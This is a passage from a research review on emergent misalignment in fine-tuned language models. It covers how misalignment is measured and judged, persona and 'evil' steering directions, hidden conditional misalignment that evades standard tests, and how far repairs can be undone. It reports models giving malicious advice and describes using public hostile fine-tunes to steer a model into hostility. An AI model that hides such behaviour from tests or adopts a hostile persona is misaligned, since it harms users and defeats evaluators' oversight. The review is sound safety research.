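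Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, repeated the scatological experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. Of 1,039 coherent answers, 47 were misaligned, or 4.5 per cent. The rate was 5.9 per cent for a model trained on 5,000 harmless but unpopular opinions about art, music and colours. They cite a rate of 4.0 per cent from an earlier study that used insecure code. If harmless data can produce as many misaligned answers as harmful data, a rate of a few per cent is weak evidence that the training data were malicious. The cause may only be that fine-tuning on something unusual weakened the model's existing safety training.

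### Rude wording and harmful intent

A toxicity classifier scores only wording, so it would probably misjudge the worst cases in these experiments, giving a near-zero score to a polite answer that tells a parent to give vinegar to a child who has swallowed bleach and a very high score to the harmless description of the seed vault. A model judge should do better because it is told to assess harm, but megasilverfist's results show that it can also mistake swearing for harm.

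A model that copied /pol/ would therefore have a toxicity score similar to the board's whether or not it ever gave dangerous advice, and a low score would not show that such a model was safe. This distinction does not excuse racist abuse, because a slur aimed at a group can itself hurt the people who read it, even without any further plan to harm them.

Domingues and colleagues measured abuse separately from other harms, which is useful because training on their narrow datasets often increased both, but not always by the same amount. On their scale, which goes up to 1, the average increase for Gemma 3 12B was 0.17 for abuse and 0.59 for deception. For Ministral 3 14B, both were 0.64. The deception figures are harder to interpret because the models already deceived often before training, which leaves less room for an increase and can make a modest change look large.

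In 68 per cent of the compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions from the insecure-code study, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of behaviour. A single score is therefore not enough to distinguish a rude model from a deceitful one. For a profane model, a researcher could have another model rewrite each answer in neutral language before it is judged. If the score improves a lot and the rewriting has not removed the harm as well, the judge was mostly reacting to the swearing.

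### Doubts about the size of the effect

The 20 per cent figure for GPT-4o comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had registered in advance, the rate was 6 per cent, as Schreiber and Goldstein point out. The lower rate is a fairer estimate of how often the model would misbehave, and it is still well above zero.

Training open models on insecure code often has very little effect. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, found that about 2 per cent of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's answers were misaligned, most of them in response to two of the eight questions. Schreiber and Goldstein compared training on insecure and secure code in 12 open models, with two runs each. Only the two largest chat models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned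 in both runs. In Domingues and colleagues' tests, the average rate of misaligned answers to the eight questions was 0.00 after training on insecure code, although discrimination increased.

Betley and colleagues reply that the effect grows as models become more capable. They found it nearly absent in weaker models, while GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time. Capability cannot be the whole explanation, since model size had no clear effect in Domingues and colleagues' tests. The choice of data seems to matter more. Training on bad advice produced high rates of misaligned answers in a 14-billion-parameter model and in the smaller Llama model that Vetter and colleagues trained. The sceptics have good reason to doubt that insecure code is a general danger to small models, but much weaker reason to doubt that harmful advice is. For 12 of their datasets, Domingues and colleagues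 also trained models on good answers to the same prompts, and those models barely changed.

Small rates depend heavily on the judge. Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers from their scatological model in several ways:

| Judge and method | Misaligned answers (%), excluding scores on the boundary | Misaligned answers (%), including them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, single score | 3.15 | 6.78 |
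| GPT-4o mini, weighted average of possible scores | 4.52 | 4.52 |
| GPT-5 mini, single score | 5.18 | 7.18 |

The highest rate is more than twice the lowest, even though the model's answers are identical. A weighted average rarely falls exactly on 30, so it avoids the boundary problem, but it does not settle which judge to use.

Details of the training data can mislead researchers too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice. After they retrained the model on safe advice, further training on risky advice no longer seemed to affect it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once they matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again. Bostock's control could have a similar flaw if the ordinary answers were longer than the scatological ones.

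Hao and Andrews also object that the usual judge marked some answers as misaligned when the model had only carried over the format of its training data. A model fine-tuned on fiction, for example, may answer a serious question with a story, and one trained to write database queries may answer with a query. When Hao and Andrews described the training data to the judge and told it to ignore such answers, the measured rates of misalignment fell.

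An author of the insecure-code study replied in the comments that the team had repeatedly revised the judge's instructions and checked by hand that they worked for GPT-4o. For example, the judge had to label unrelated code separately so that it would not count as misaligned. The author thought that reporting 15 per cent instead of 5 mattered less for showing that the effect exists, since someone can read the worst answers and confirm that they are malicious, but agreed that such errors matter when researchers compare models. A comparison between a model trained on forum posts and one trained on polite text would be especially vulnerable, because the judge's bias against swearing would count against only the forum-trained model.

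## What changes inside the model, and how far it can be undone

A model judge grades an answer from its wording alone, so researchers have also studied activations, the numbers a model computes in each layer as it processes text. They can change these numbers while the model runs to test whether an internal signal produces hostility or only accompanies it. They still need judges to select examples and grade the results, so some of the judges' bias against swearing can affect these studies too.

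### Trait directions and steering

To find a trait direction, researchers compare answers that show the trait with answers that do not. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, did this for "evil" in the open model OLMo-3-7B. They combined 20 prompts with five descriptions of a malicious character, and did the same for a harmless one. A judge discarded answers that were incoherent or out of character. The researchers then averaged the activations at one layer over each set and subtracted:

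v = (average over evil answers) − (average over harmless answers)

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but the method works the same way in two dimensions. If the activations for the evil answers average (3, 1) and those for the harmless ones average (1, 1), then v is (2, 0), which points along the first axis. An answer at (2.5, 4) scores 2.5 along that direction. Its second coordinate doesn't affect the score because both sets have the same average there.

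Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations as the model writes:

new activation = old activation + α·v

With α at 0.5, the answer at (2.5, 4) moves to (3.5, 4) and should become more hostile. With α at −1, it moves to (0.5, 4) and should become less hostile. Li and colleagues used a negative α to make their 4chan-trained OLMo-1B models less toxic.

The subtraction captures every consistent difference between the two sets, so if the evil answers were also shorter, v would partly represent length. Researchers therefore need to check that steering with v makes a model hostile and that steering with a random direction of the same size does not.

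Some models refuse to write evil examples at all. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports this problem with the 20-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. The solution was to extract the direction from a publicly available "amoral" fine-tune of the same model and add it to the original. The original's average score for evil then reached 62, though its answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 44. A published hostile fine-tune can therefore help someone make the original model hostile without further training.

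### The toxic persona feature

Subtracting averages works only for a trait that researchers have already thought of. Wang and colleagues instead used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a long list of directions:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here h is the activation, b is a constant, each d is a direction, and each a is that direction's strength in the current text. Training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero for any one token. Researchers call each direction a feature, and they can often guess what it represents by reading the texts in which it is strongest.

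Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on a middle layer of GPT-4o. They measured which features became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, picked 1,000 candidates and steered the model with each. Ten had the strongest effect on misalignment.

The strongest was the "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text, it is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. It also responds to prompts that assign a chat model a role to get past its refusals. When the researchers raised the feature in the original GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers in the style of a comically evil character. Lowering it in the misaligned models suppressed their malicious answers. In both cases, the researchers limited the steering so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent.

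The change in this feature also separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones, which is less surprising given that Wang and colleagues had selected the feature partly because it rose in misaligned models. The feature is more interesting as an early warning, because it rose substantially when only 5 per cent of the training answers were bad, a level at which the test questions did not yet reveal any misalignment.

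Vetter and colleagues found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening one of them in Gemma 3 27B made 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning on harmful advice. The steered model's answers included cruel plans, sometimes labelled hypothetical, and descriptions of itself as a "harmful assistant". Strengthening random features almost never had such an effect, so disturbing a model's activations is not enough to make it malicious.

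### Selecting a villain or confusing the characters

These results support the view that fine-tuning selects a villainous character that the model learned to imitate during pretraining, along with many other kinds of people. If such a character would be likely to give the harmful answers in the fine-tuning data, making the model write more like that character lowers the loss on all of those answers at once. The model also picks up the character's other habits, which explains why the malice spreads to new subjects.

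This account predicts that the hostile direction exists before fine-tuning, and it does. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract an "evil" direction after only 0.22 per cent of OLMo-3's pretraining. Directions from early checkpoints still worked on the finished chat model, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final version. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.)

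Their results also support the distinction between rudeness and malice. Fine-tuning on polite examples weakened the effect of the "impolite" direction, but the effect of the "evil" direction weakened only at the next stage, when preference training penalised harmful content. Training a model only to be polite may therefore leave its capacity for malice largely intact.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. If so, its portrayals of other characters, such as a nurse or a tour guide, should become cruder and less stable. Those portrayals should stay as consistent as before if training only selected a villainous character.

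To test this, they had four models play 100 characters, each answering 30 questions about morality ten times on a scale from 0 to 5. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 73 per cent of its answers, up from 19 per cent. But a version trained on secure code did so in 48 per cent, so the harmful content cannot account for the whole change. The two versions differed more on a personality questionnaire. GPT-4o gave extreme answers 30 per cent of the time before fine-tuning, 27 per cent after training on secure code and 60 per cent after training on insecure code.

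The answers also became less repeatable. Costa and Vicente define robustness as

R = 1 / (average standard deviation of repeated answers)

It fell by 75 per cent on average after training on insecure code and by 60 per cent after training on secure code, so most of the instability seems to come from fine-tuning in general. A general loss of ability is unlikely to explain the rest, as the models showed no detectable loss of accuracy on the MMLU exam.

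Inside one of the models, Qwen3-235B, Costa and Vicente measured how many directions the differences between 1,000 characters occupied. They used the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where each λ is the variance along one direction. Two directions with equal variance give a PR of 2, while variances of 3 and 1 give 1.6. Shifting every character equally towards villainy would leave PR unchanged. In the final layer, PR was 10.5 per cent lower after insecure-code training, about 7 percentage points more than the change after secure-code training. Averaged over all 94 layers, the extra fall was only half a point. This is weak evidence because it comes from one training run of each kind, and a villain could also be selected in a more complicated way than by an equal shift.

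The moral questionnaire provides better evidence against pure selection. The original models gave low ratings to care and fairness when they played a toxic character, but most of the models trained on insecure code rated these values and nearly everything else highly when they were not playing a role.

In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also see the problem as a destabilised good character. They trained three models to recognise their own writing, which reduced misalignment whether the training came before or after the harmful data. When it came first, it was the only method they compared that consistently helped without worsening any measure. These results fit the idea that a more stable character resists harmful training, but they do not show what changed inside the models.

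Both processes probably occur. Selection explains why the models express recognisable malice, since confusion alone could just as easily make them incoherent or bland. Confusion explains why they become erratic even when playing someone else. Selection seems more important in deliberately hostile models like those of Su and colleagues, which learned from answers in one consistent voice and kept their general knowledge. Asking such a model to play the same 100 characters could test this. GPT-4chan is harder to explain, because it learned from thousands of posters and had no assistant character to lose.

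### More than one hostile direction

Hostile models may rely on different internal directions, so a developer may not be able to find a single direction and suppress it in all of them. Wang and colleagues' ten features have different effects. Raising the toxic persona feature leads to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire can cause errors. Vetter and colleagues found three features in Gemma 2 that each produced a different kind of extremism, one of which involved fantasies of world rule.

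*Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) extracted hostile directions from Qwen2.5 models trained on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice. The code and medical directions had a cosine similarity of 0.27, and the other pairs ranged from 0.03 to 0.12. For comparison, repeated training runs on the same code gave directions with similarities of 0.75 to 0.84.

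These figures depend on a correction called whitening, which keeps dimensions where all activations vary widely from dominating the comparison. The similarity between the financial and sports directions was 0.57 without whitening and 0.04 with it. Studies that skip this step may therefore overestimate how much the directions have in common.

When Drake and Eberstadt removed the medical model's own hostile direction, its rate of misaligned answers fell from 21 to 10 per cent. Removing the direction from the code model had no such effect. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) likewise found no general direction that worked across different misaligned models. It did find that a question's distance from the training data, measured in the original model's activations, predicted how malicious a model's answer would be. Closer questions drew more malice, and the correlation between distance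 and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

The training method also affects whether a model becomes broadly hostile. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA add-ons of different sizes. At rank 1, the smallest, 10.4 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The rate fell to 1.3 per cent at rank 64 and was about 0.3 per cent with full fine-tuning. LoRA moved the model's activations towards the hostile direction, but full fine-tuning moved them slightly away from it.

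Drake and Eberstadt attribute this to capacity. A small add-on has too little capacity to learn to write insecure code as a separate skill, so it reaches a lower loss by strengthening a hostile character that the model already has. Full fine-tuning can learn just the narrow skill. The add-on's small size may therefore make the damage broader.

Full fine-tuning can still make a model misaligned. When the researchers fully fine-tuned the same model on bad medical advice, about 22 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Wang and colleagues also made GPT-4o misaligned by fully fine-tuning it on insecure code. Small add-ons had no special effect in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Someone making a hostile model would normally train it on openly hostile answers, which are more like the medical advice than the code, so full fine-tuning would probably not contain the hostility.

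### Predicting harmful data and steering during training

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method that Moskvoretskii and colleagues adapted. Chen and colleagues also used it to screen training data, by measuring how far a dataset's answers lie along directions such as "evil". This should work best on openly malicious answers and may miss data that cause harm in other ways.

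*Knowingly Wrong* (2026), which links misalignment to training a model against its own beliefs, compared two kinds of training text for the same seven false facts. The "instructed" kind scored higher than the "immersive" kind on sycophancy for every fact, but lower on evil. A screen for evil alone would have missed the difference in sycophancy. Even a screen with eight directions, like the one in this study, cannot detect a problem that none of them represents.

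Drake and Eberstadt tried another predictor, the effect on the training loss of a small push along the hostile direction. A steeper slope means that hostility matters more to the model's performance on the training data. They measured it in fully fine-tuned models and also had the harm in each dataset rated for explicitness:

| Training data | Explicitness of harm | Size of loss slope | Misaligned answers (%) |
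|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.004 | 0.1 |
| Extreme sports advice | 66.1 | 0.106 | 6.4 |
| Financial advice | 53.1 | 0.130 | 13.9 |
| Medical advice | 48.0 | 0.150 | 21.7 |

Slope ranks the four datasets correctly, unlike explicitness. But a random ranking of four items would be correct one time in 24, and these slopes come from models that had already finished training, so nobody could have used them as a warning beforehand.

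Chen and colleagues also proposed preventative steering, which adds the unwanted direction, such as "evil", to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. The reasoning is that the steering already supplies the hostility needed to fit the training answers, so training builds less of it into the weights. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* reports that the method suppressed unwanted traits in the original study while largely preserving MMLU scores.

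The follow-up measured one drawback of steering by teaching Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 new facts, which also made it invent false information more often. After ordinary training, the model answered 93 per cent of questions about the new facts correctly. Using preventative steering to stop the extra inventions reduced this to 79 per cent, and steering the finished model instead reduced it to 37 per cent. When the researchers applied the "evil" direction while training on harmless medical answers, the model stayed harmless and its MMLU score barely changed.

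MMLU scores can miss other side effects. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on sycophancy and on inventing facts. Even at the strongest setting, models trained to invent facts scored at least 70 per cent for that trait. Yet attacks designed to get harmful answers succeeded far less often, with the rate on Qwen2.5-7B falling from 72 to 4 per cent. With sycophancy, attacks on Llama 3.1 8B became slightly more successful. Tang and colleagues may have suppressed the traits less than the follow-up did because they steered only one layer, while the follow-up steered all of them. They did not test the "evil" direction.

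Subtracting the hostile direction during training can make a model more misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt did this while training a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, its misalignment rate rose from 24 to 50 per cent, apparently because the training compensated by building more hostility into the weights. Steering with random directions caused no increase.

### Retraining a hostile model

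Further training can quickly restore ordinary behaviour, at least on the usual tests. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code. Only 0.1 per cent of its answers were then misaligned, a figure that came from one ambiguous answer. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour remained slightly above their original levels after the further training.

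Rao and colleagues at first restored Qwen2.5-14B's good behaviour with only 40 examples of safe financial advice, but the model recovered this quickly mostly because the answer lengths in their data were mismatched. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) reports that retraining restored one model's good behaviour from every saved stage of its harmful training.

A model that passes the usual tests may still have its hostile character. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had been fine-tuned on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on 10,000 ordinary helpful answers. It then behaved well on the standard questions. But when a prompt asked it to write its answer as a Python string, like the code in its old training data, 0.41 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

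Mixing good and bad examples hid much more of the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on data that was 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent helpful chat. Fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the rate was 25 per cent with the Python prompt. They trained another version on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

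Su and colleagues planted their triggers on purpose, whereas these triggers arose by accident from the subject or format of the bad examples. A model trained on /pol/ and then retrained to be polite might relapse in the same way when a prompt looks like a numbered thread, but nobody in these studies tested such a model. They mostly repaired models trained on bad code or bad advice, so it is also unclear how many examples it would take to restore one trained to be openly hateful.

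A related method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the harmful training examples. This makes the model less likely to be malicious without the instruction. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, a similar method that presented the insecure code as a legitimate exercise cut misalignment from 4.75 per cent to zero. But Dubiński and colleagues found that the model could become malicious again under other instructions, including harmless ones. The rates were especially high when the instruction told the model to speak bluntly and not worry about offending people, which many makers of rude assistants would tell it to do anyway.

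### What a person with the weights can do

A company that runs a model on its own servers can steer every answer and check the model's activations for signs of malice. With an open-weight model, each user decides whether to do either. Steering is an extra step in the software that runs the model, so a user can leave it out or reverse its direction.

Building the correction into the weights makes it only slightly harder to remove. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tested such edits in five models. Later fine-tuning left the edits in place, but the behaviour they were meant to change sometimes returned. Rao and colleagues' repaired model also became misaligned again after further training on risky advice.

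Preventative steering and inoculation depend even more on cooperation, because the person training the model has to choose to apply them. They are useful to a developer worried about accidental damage, but someone making a hostile fine-tune has no reason to use them. Releasing a repaired version also doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded.
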